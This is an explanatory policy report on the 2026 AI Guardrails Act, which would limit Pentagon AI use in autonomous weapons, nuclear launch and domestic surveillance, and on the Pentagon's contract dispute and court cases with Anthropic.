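# The AI Guardrails Act of 2026: Senator Slotkin's bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI

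## The rules on military AI before 2026, and how Congress can change them

Senator Elissa Slotkin, Democrat of Michigan, introduced the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S. 4113) on March 17, 2026. The bill would limit three uses of artificial intelligence (AI) by the Department of Defense: lethal force by autonomous weapons, the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons, and the monitoring of people inside the United States. It does not oppose military AI in general, and its text opens with a statement that the country must adopt AI aggressively in its armed forces.

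Slotkin is a former CIA analyst who served three tours in Iraq and later held a senior Pentagon post in international security affairs. She won a House seat in 2018 and a Senate seat in 2024. She sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, to which the Senate referred her bill.

An executive order of September 5, 2025 gave the Department of Defense the secondary designation "Department of War," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper from Congress's research staff. The Trump administration uses that name, but the legal name is still Department of Defense because Congress set it in a statute, and a president cannot amend a statute by order. Slotkin's proposal depends on the same principle, since a president could not change its limits on military AI by order if Congress enacted them.

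### Statutes and directives

The Constitution ranks above all other federal rules. Statutes come next. A bill becomes a statute when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Below statutes are the president's orders and memoranda, which direct the executive branch and must comply with the Constitution and statutes. The directives that a department issues to its own staff rank lowest and must comply with all the rules above them.

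The executive branch can change directives and executive orders on its own, and faster than Congress can change a statute. The Secretary of Defense or a deputy can replace a directive by signing a new one. A president can cancel a predecessor's order on the first day in office, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. To repeal a statute, Congress has to pass another one, which requires a majority in both chambers and usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate.

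The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and has since revised it, without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the department amended it in May 2017. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. A review in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found the new version clearer but not much different in substance. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive again and made the update subject to annual review.

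Until 2026 Congress had mostly asked for information about the directive. The Congressional Research Service lists three such requirements, each from a different year's defense policy act:

- The act for fiscal year 2024 obliges the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons.
- The act for 2025 requires a yearly report, through the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
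- The act for 2026 requires notice of any waiver that the department issues under the directive.

All three leave the department free to decide what the directive requires. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, argues against relying on such a text because the executive branch can reinterpret its directives, waive them or "quietly" revise them without congressional approval. "Quietly" is a little strong, given the 30-day notice, but the committees get no vote.

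Codifying a policy means putting it into a statute, so that only Congress can change it. Slotkin's bill partly codifies Directive 3000.09 by citing the version dated January 25, 2023. If the bill became law, the department could still write a new directive, but the statutory duty would remain tied to the 2023 version.

Statutes have weaknesses too. Presidents sometimes argue that a law intrudes on their constitutional power as commander in chief, and courts are often reluctant to settle such disputes. Congress can also write exceptions into a law or leave its key words undefined, which lets officials decide in practice how much it constrains them. And a rule that is hard to change can become outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, Republican of South Dakota, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Michael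 Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters had designed it to adapt to new technology. But he still thought Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions about force into law. These positions are compatible if the statute sets a general principle and leaves the testing and review procedures, which probably need revising more often, to the directive.

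Before 2026, human control over lethal force and nuclear launch rested mainly on Pentagon policy. For lethal force, the main policy was Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Surveillance inside the United States came under general laws written without AI in mind, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, both of which appear in the summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* from Senator Slotkin's office.

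### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does more than by how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets on its own, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact.

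Many people describe the same distinctions in terms of a decision loop. According to the Congressional Research Service, a human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" when the operator can only watch and halt an engagement, and "out of the loop" when the weapon is fully autonomous. The Pentagon calls a weapon with a human on the loop an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive classifies these as autonomous weapons, so a law that limits autonomous weapons also covers them unless it makes an exception.

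Some real systems fit the categories more easily than others. The examples below come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

| Position of the human | Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target and explodes. In earlier versions an operator largely piloted it until the final dive, though it could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link. |
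| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, which has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s that detects enemy radar emitters and attacks them. |

The Altius is hard to classify. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final call to attack or abort. Used that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, which defines a semi-autonomous system by what the weapon "is intended to" do. The same drone can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owner sets it up and what orders the crew has.

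The reverse can also happen. The Turkish manufacturer STM says a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. STM disputes this. An outside observer with only the wreckage and a product brochure may have no way to tell whether a drone acted autonomously.

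Another difficulty is defining a group of targets. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. An article in Just Security argues that the Pentagon has not made clear how narrowly an operator must define such a group. Under the 2023 directive, a general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a particular model of tank. But the directive does not resolve a case that the article describes, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

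The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive does not contain it either. Yet in June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be accurate in practice, but it is wrong about the directive's text, which sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

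### What the bill means by artificial intelligence

Slotkin's bill uses the definition of AI from a 2020 statute, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401 (U.S. Code, 2024). The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. The definition is broad, and seems to cover both a language model that summarizes intelligence reports and the image-recognition software in a drone.

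AI and autonomy overlap but are not the same. The Harpy was hunting radars three decades before the current generation of AI, and it is debatable whether its electronics meet the statutory definition of AI. The bill limits the use of AI in autonomous weapons, so it might not cover a weapon that follows simple fixed rules.

AI can also help kill people without an autonomous weapon. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyzes intelligence data and helps officers decide what to strike. Small Wars Journal cites a report in The New Yorker that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. A human chooses the target, at least formally. The directive covers only weapon systems, and software that recommends targets may well not count as one.

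### How a defense bill moves through Congress

A member of either chamber introduces a bill, and the presiding officer refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. Bills on the military go to the Armed Services Committee of the House or the Senate. Most bills go no further. The committee does not have to hold a hearing or a vote, and a bill it approves must still compete for time on the floor. Both chambers must pass the bill in identical words before it can go to the president.

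For this reason, senators who want to change military policy usually aim for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes the Pentagon's programs. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, and members of both parties treat it as a bill that has to pass. A senator may introduce a short bill with little hope that it will pass alone, so that finished wording is ready when the committee starts on the NDAA. Once the NDAA becomes law, its provisions have the same force as any other statute, although Congress gives some an end date.

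Each Armed Services Committee starts from a draft prepared by its leaders and staff, called the base text. Members then propose amendments and vote on them at a session called the markup. A provision in the base text stays in the bill unless a majority votes to remove it, while adding a new one requires a majority in favor. In June 2026, the Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, Democrat of Arizona, on human responsibility for the use of force. The committee sent the whole bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war in Iran, as Small Wars Journal reported. A senator's vote on the NDAA therefore doesn't reliably show what that senator thinks of any one provision.

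Each chamber may then amend the bill further on the floor. The House and the Senate normally produce different versions, and senior members of the two committees then negotiate a single text, either in a formal conference or, as often in recent years, in private talks. The negotiators can keep, weaken or drop a provision that only one chamber adopted. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, usually with no chance to amend it, and the president signs or vetoes it.

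A Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A sponsor can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and starts from the beginning.

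## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, from January 2026

The bill grew out of a contract dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three competitors, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, which sued to obtain the contract documents, reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that the companies were to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

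Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers. For example, the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

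### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the department's three million personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

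On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and accepted more risk from imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what its makers intend) to move faster.

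"Any lawful use" permits whatever the law does not forbid. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, so under that phrase it could set many of its own limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Amodei also published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said publicly that the department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

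The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers defense systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

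### What each side argued

Amodei refused on February 26. On surveillance, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that "the law has not yet caught up with the rapidly growing capabilities of AI". The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at a scale no staff of human analysts could match.

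Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He concluded that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, but offered to help the military move to another supplier.

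Hegseth answered on February 27 in a post on X, which the California court reproduced in full. He demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The post is full of insults, but it also contains a serious argument about democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product may support, it has a share in military policy that no voter gave it, and another company with worse values could claim the same power.

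The Pentagon also had a practical objection, that a commander under missile attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Michael said in a court declaration that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that private companies should not take part in operational decisions. Still, if Michael described the offer correctly, it does look as though the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's approval for each exception.

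The Pentagon answered that the law already forbade the surveillance Anthropic feared. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that in its own talks with the department, the department made clear that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This does not fully address Amodei's concern, which was about data the government can legally buy. The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance", in which case a promise to obey the law would not resolve their disagreement.

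A weakness of the reliability argument is that it applies only until models are reliable enough, and someone has to decide when they are. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would have decided. The Pentagon thought the decision belonged to the military, which already has a procedure for testing and approving autonomous weapons.

### The break and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and similar users had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. That ban went well beyond the usual effect of a designation, which is to keep a company's products out of sensitive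 defense systems.

The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page memo from Michael dated March 2, a formal determination that Hegseth signed on March 3, and notice to Anthropic on March 4. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Yet on the morning of March 4 he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The California court found the email hard to reconcile with a memo describing an unacceptable threat to national security.

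In his March 5 statement, Amodei said the letter was narrower than Hegseth's post and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also apologized for the tone of a leaked internal message in which he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater".

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Michael wrote in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. The operation was apparently the raid of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor, about its technology's part in the raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*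 (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the raid, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that the military used AI to plan the raid, but does not specify which tools or for which tasks. It also reports that American forces used AI-powered targeting tools to strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, but does not say who supplied the figure. If the figure is right, the forces hit about 42 targets an hour, though the rate alone does not show how long anyone spent on each decision, since many teams can work at once. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’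 in Iran conflict*, the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in Iran and said that humans made the final decisions.

Claude was probably among those tools. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombardment for purposes including "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school. The strike killed 120 children according to The Intercept, and reportedly over 100 according to Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know.

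Based on public reports, none of this broke either of Anthropic's limits. Claude may have helped people find and choose targets, but nobody has reported that it fired on them by itself. Amodei's statement listed operational planning and intelligence analysis among the uses he was proud to support. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, whether in a contract or a statute, would not stop people from using AI to help find and choose targets.

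### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed an agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said the agreement ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

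The contract lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes". It bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". On its own this clause forbids very little, because the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop. Where policy allows a weapon to choose its own targets, the clause seems to allow it too.

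OpenAI put more weight on technical safeguards. The Pentagon would reach the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI would not install it on "edge" devices, such as the computer inside a drone. The company would run its own safety software, which it could update, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI argued that the cloud arrangement ruled out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon with a working data link, which could in principle take instructions from a distant data center.

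Critics doubted that the legal language would last. One told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the published terms would prevent the government from changing the policies those terms rely on. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, as Slotkin's bill would later do, but it gives no date for "Department policy" or "applicable DoD directives".

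The surveillance clause drew the most criticism. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implies that some monitoring was acceptable. After the backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording, which OpenAI published on March 2. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, the case Amodei had raised. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language. Because the wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" monitoring, it might not prohibit a search that accidentally collects Americans' information.

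The Pentagon agreed to a written limit on surveillance with OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. The limits differed mainly in form. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" first and presented its limits as consistent with existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that applied even where existing law set none.

Outsiders cannot easily check what OpenAI finally agreed to. In September, The Intercept published a contract document asking for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said it had rejected this wording in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and said the final version would follow later. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Google and xAI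 also reached agreements for classified networks. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on those two companies, but it was still waiting for the classified-network contracts.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It needed two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges to decisions under one of them must be filed in the D.C. Circuit.

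The older statute, from 2010, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the danger that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. A company that openly refuses to sell for certain purposes is hard to describe as a saboteur, but it is less clear whether it manipulates its product.

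The California court suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It held that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. It also held that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it, and by the time of the ruling the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also noted that officials were still talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, its newer model, in sensitive work. But it accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

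The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. It weighed what it called a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology in wartime. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures stood. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 hearing. Her description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

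On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the 2010 law, but said it did not govern the broader act.

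Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, and she read all of them as deliberate, deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, though Katsas was right that the newer definition is wider than the older one.

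Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, listed the case as still open in mid-November in its entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

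### Contracts or law

The cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to let the military use its AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for those purposes. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon free to buy from a company with no such limits.

The main weakness of putting limits in contracts is that a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can change it without telling anyone. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to find out, and then give up an important customer. Some critics of the military's use of AI also dislike leaving these limits to companies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations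 make decisions in warfare that are properly the state's responsibility. Hegseth had made a similar complaint from the other side of the debate.

A statute would meet both objections, because elected lawmakers would set the limits and the Pentagon would have to follow them whichever model it used. Companies can still adjust their terms faster than Congress can change a law as they learn how a new model fails. But a vendor's knowledge of its model is a better reason for it to advise on the limits than to decide them.

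On March 11, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* reported that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was writing a bill to put "commonsense safeguards" on AI in warfare and surveillance. A person familiar with the plans said Schiff saw the annual defense bill as one possible way to pass it. Schiff introduced his bill later in the spring. Also on March 11, Senator Mark Kelly said it was reasonable for any contractor to expect that there are "things we should and shouldn't be doing" in the military. The administration's treatment of Anthropic had critics in both parties, and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, called it "sophomoric". Slotkin introduced her bill on March 17.

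## March 17, 2026: the bill as introduced and the first reactions

Slotkin had asked for such a law on February 26, the day Amodei refused Hegseth's terms. At an Armed Services Committee hearing that day, she told Mark Ditlevson, Trump's nominee for assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense, that the military has "really no law" to guide its use of AI, and she blamed both parties in Congress (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nominations of*, 2026). She asked her colleagues to deal with the problem in the NDAA.

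Slotkin also asked Ditlevson whether his office was running any mass surveillance of Americans. He said it was not, to his knowledge, and that it focused on writing policy. When she asked him to confirm that the law bars the Pentagon from targeting Americans for their views, he said he was not "intimately familiar" with the wording of the statutes and would defer to the department's lawyers. She told him to get to know the law "really quickly". His answer doesn't reveal much about Pentagon policy, since nominees often leave legal questions to lawyers.

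When Senator Slotkin introduced the bill, she argued that Congress was "behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI" and should start with the Pentagon, according to her office's press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). "Left and right limits" is a military term for the edges of the area into which a soldier may fire. She called the bill "just common sense" and said the country had to win the AI race against China.

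Slotkin also argued that the quarrel with Anthropic might not have happened if these limits had already been law, as the technology site BGR reported in *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. Her argument has some merit, because Hegseth demanded "any lawful use", and a use that a statute forbids is not lawful. Anthropic could therefore have accepted the phrase with less compromise of its principles. But the bill's limits differ from Anthropic's. The bill covers nuclear launch, which was not among the company's two conditions, and it lets the Secretary of Defense waive the limit on autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's terms did not.

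### The parts of the bill

The official Senate text has a short title and one working section. That section has four parts: a statement of opinion called a "sense of Congress", three prohibitions, a waiver and a definition of AI. The waiver applies only to autonomous weapons but takes up more than half the text, mostly because it lists what the Secretary would have to tell Congress.

In the bill's opening statement, Congress would declare that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces to keep its military preeminence, while ensuring that the Pentagon's use of AI is secure and reliable. Slotkin took the sentence almost word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the bill cites.

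A sense of Congress records an opinion and has no force of law, even in a bill that the president has signed. Agencies still watch for such statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016), because Congress may follow up with a binding rule if they ignore them. In this case the Pentagon needed little encouragement to use AI. Emil Michael told an Armed Services subcommittee in May that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used its generative AI tools, compared with 80,000 before it launched GenAI.mil (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

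The bill opens by endorsing the adoption of AI, probably partly for political reasons. Opponents of limits on military AI can say that such limits help China, and Slotkin, a Democrat in a Republican Senate, needed Republican votes. Quoting the administration's own plan made it harder for opponents to call her bill hostile to AI. The plan's condition that military AI be "secure and reliable" also gave her a basis for the limits.

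She seems to believe the sentence too. At the May hearing, where she was the subcommittee's senior Democrat, she compared AI to the nuclear race and said it "does really matter" who gets to the most capable AI first. She understood China to be 6 to 12 months behind. In a one-page summary, her office urges the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale", although it asks for "verified and validated" systems. Her office also argues that militaries must reserve some decisions for people "regardless of the merits" of leaving them to AI, which would apply even if the AI were more accurate.

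The opening could still matter a little. Lawyers sometimes look to a law's statements of purpose when its requirements are vague, and the bill requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment for lethal force without defining them. A Pentagon lawyer who wanted a permissive reading could point out that Congress had also called for aggressive adoption of AI.

### The press release and the text

Slotkin's office described the three limits more simply than the bill does.

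| Limit | Press release | Bill text |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Would ban the Pentagon from firing them to kill "without human authorization" | No lethal force by such weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Other uses of AI in them must be consistent with Directive 3000.09 of January 25, 2023. |
| Nuclear weapons | Ensures that the decision to launch "rests solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines" | No use of AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" |
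| Surveillance | Prohibits the Pentagon's use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance" | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. No use of AI solely to do so to activities that the First Amendment protects or to the lawful exercise of other rights. |

The wording differs in every row. The bill does not contain the phrases "human authorization", "mass surveillance" or "Commander-in-Chief". The office also describes the weapons limit in two different ways. In the press release, humans authorize "when and how" the weapons fire, while in the one-page summary they dictate "the left and right parameters of the use of lethal force", which sounds looser.

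Senator Slotkin's office also wrote that the safeguards would apply to an AI system from development through monitoring after deployment. The bill mentions testing and later monitoring only in its list of what the Secretary must report about a waiver, though the directive it cites has its own testing rules. Neither the press release nor the summary mentions the waiver.

Early press coverage mostly followed the press release. The Hill's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026), published the next day, reported that the bill would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization". MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the same phrase, and BGR wrote of lethal force "without human input". None of the three mentioned the waiver, so their readers would have thought that the bill banned such weapons outright.

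None of them reported a Pentagon response to the bill either. BGR did report the Pentagon's earlier argument against Anthropic, that its guidelines already ruled out AI-assisted mass surveillance and machines that kill without a human making the decision. That argument predates the bill and only partly answers it. If the guidelines are as strict as the Pentagon claimed, the Pentagon would lose little by having them put into law except the power to relax them.

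Slotkin introduced the bill without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee the same day. MeriTalk found no sign of a matching bill in the House. Adam Schiff was working on his own bill, and his office told The Hill it had been in touch with industry leaders about it. Slotkin said her bill would also start a conversation about AI in the NDAA, and in June the committee wrote much of the bill into its NDAA draft.

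### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no penalty for breaking its limits and creates no right to sue. A person who suspected the Pentagon of using AI to track them would have to sue under the Constitution or another statute. Such cases are hard to bring because the government keeps most surveillance secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them or was about to.

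Someone inside the department might know more, but the bill adds no protection for whistleblowers. This gap is probably less serious, because federal law already protects service members and contractors' employees who report violations of the law to Congress or an inspector general, and those protections should cover violations of this law too.

The bill requires no routine reports. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress only when the Secretary waived the limit on an autonomous weapon, or when the department substantially changed a weapon that already had a waiver. Because the other two limits have no waiver, the bill would not require the Pentagon to tell Congress how it uses AI for surveillance or in nuclear command. Those limits are stricter on paper, but Congress would have less information to check whether the Pentagon was obeying them.

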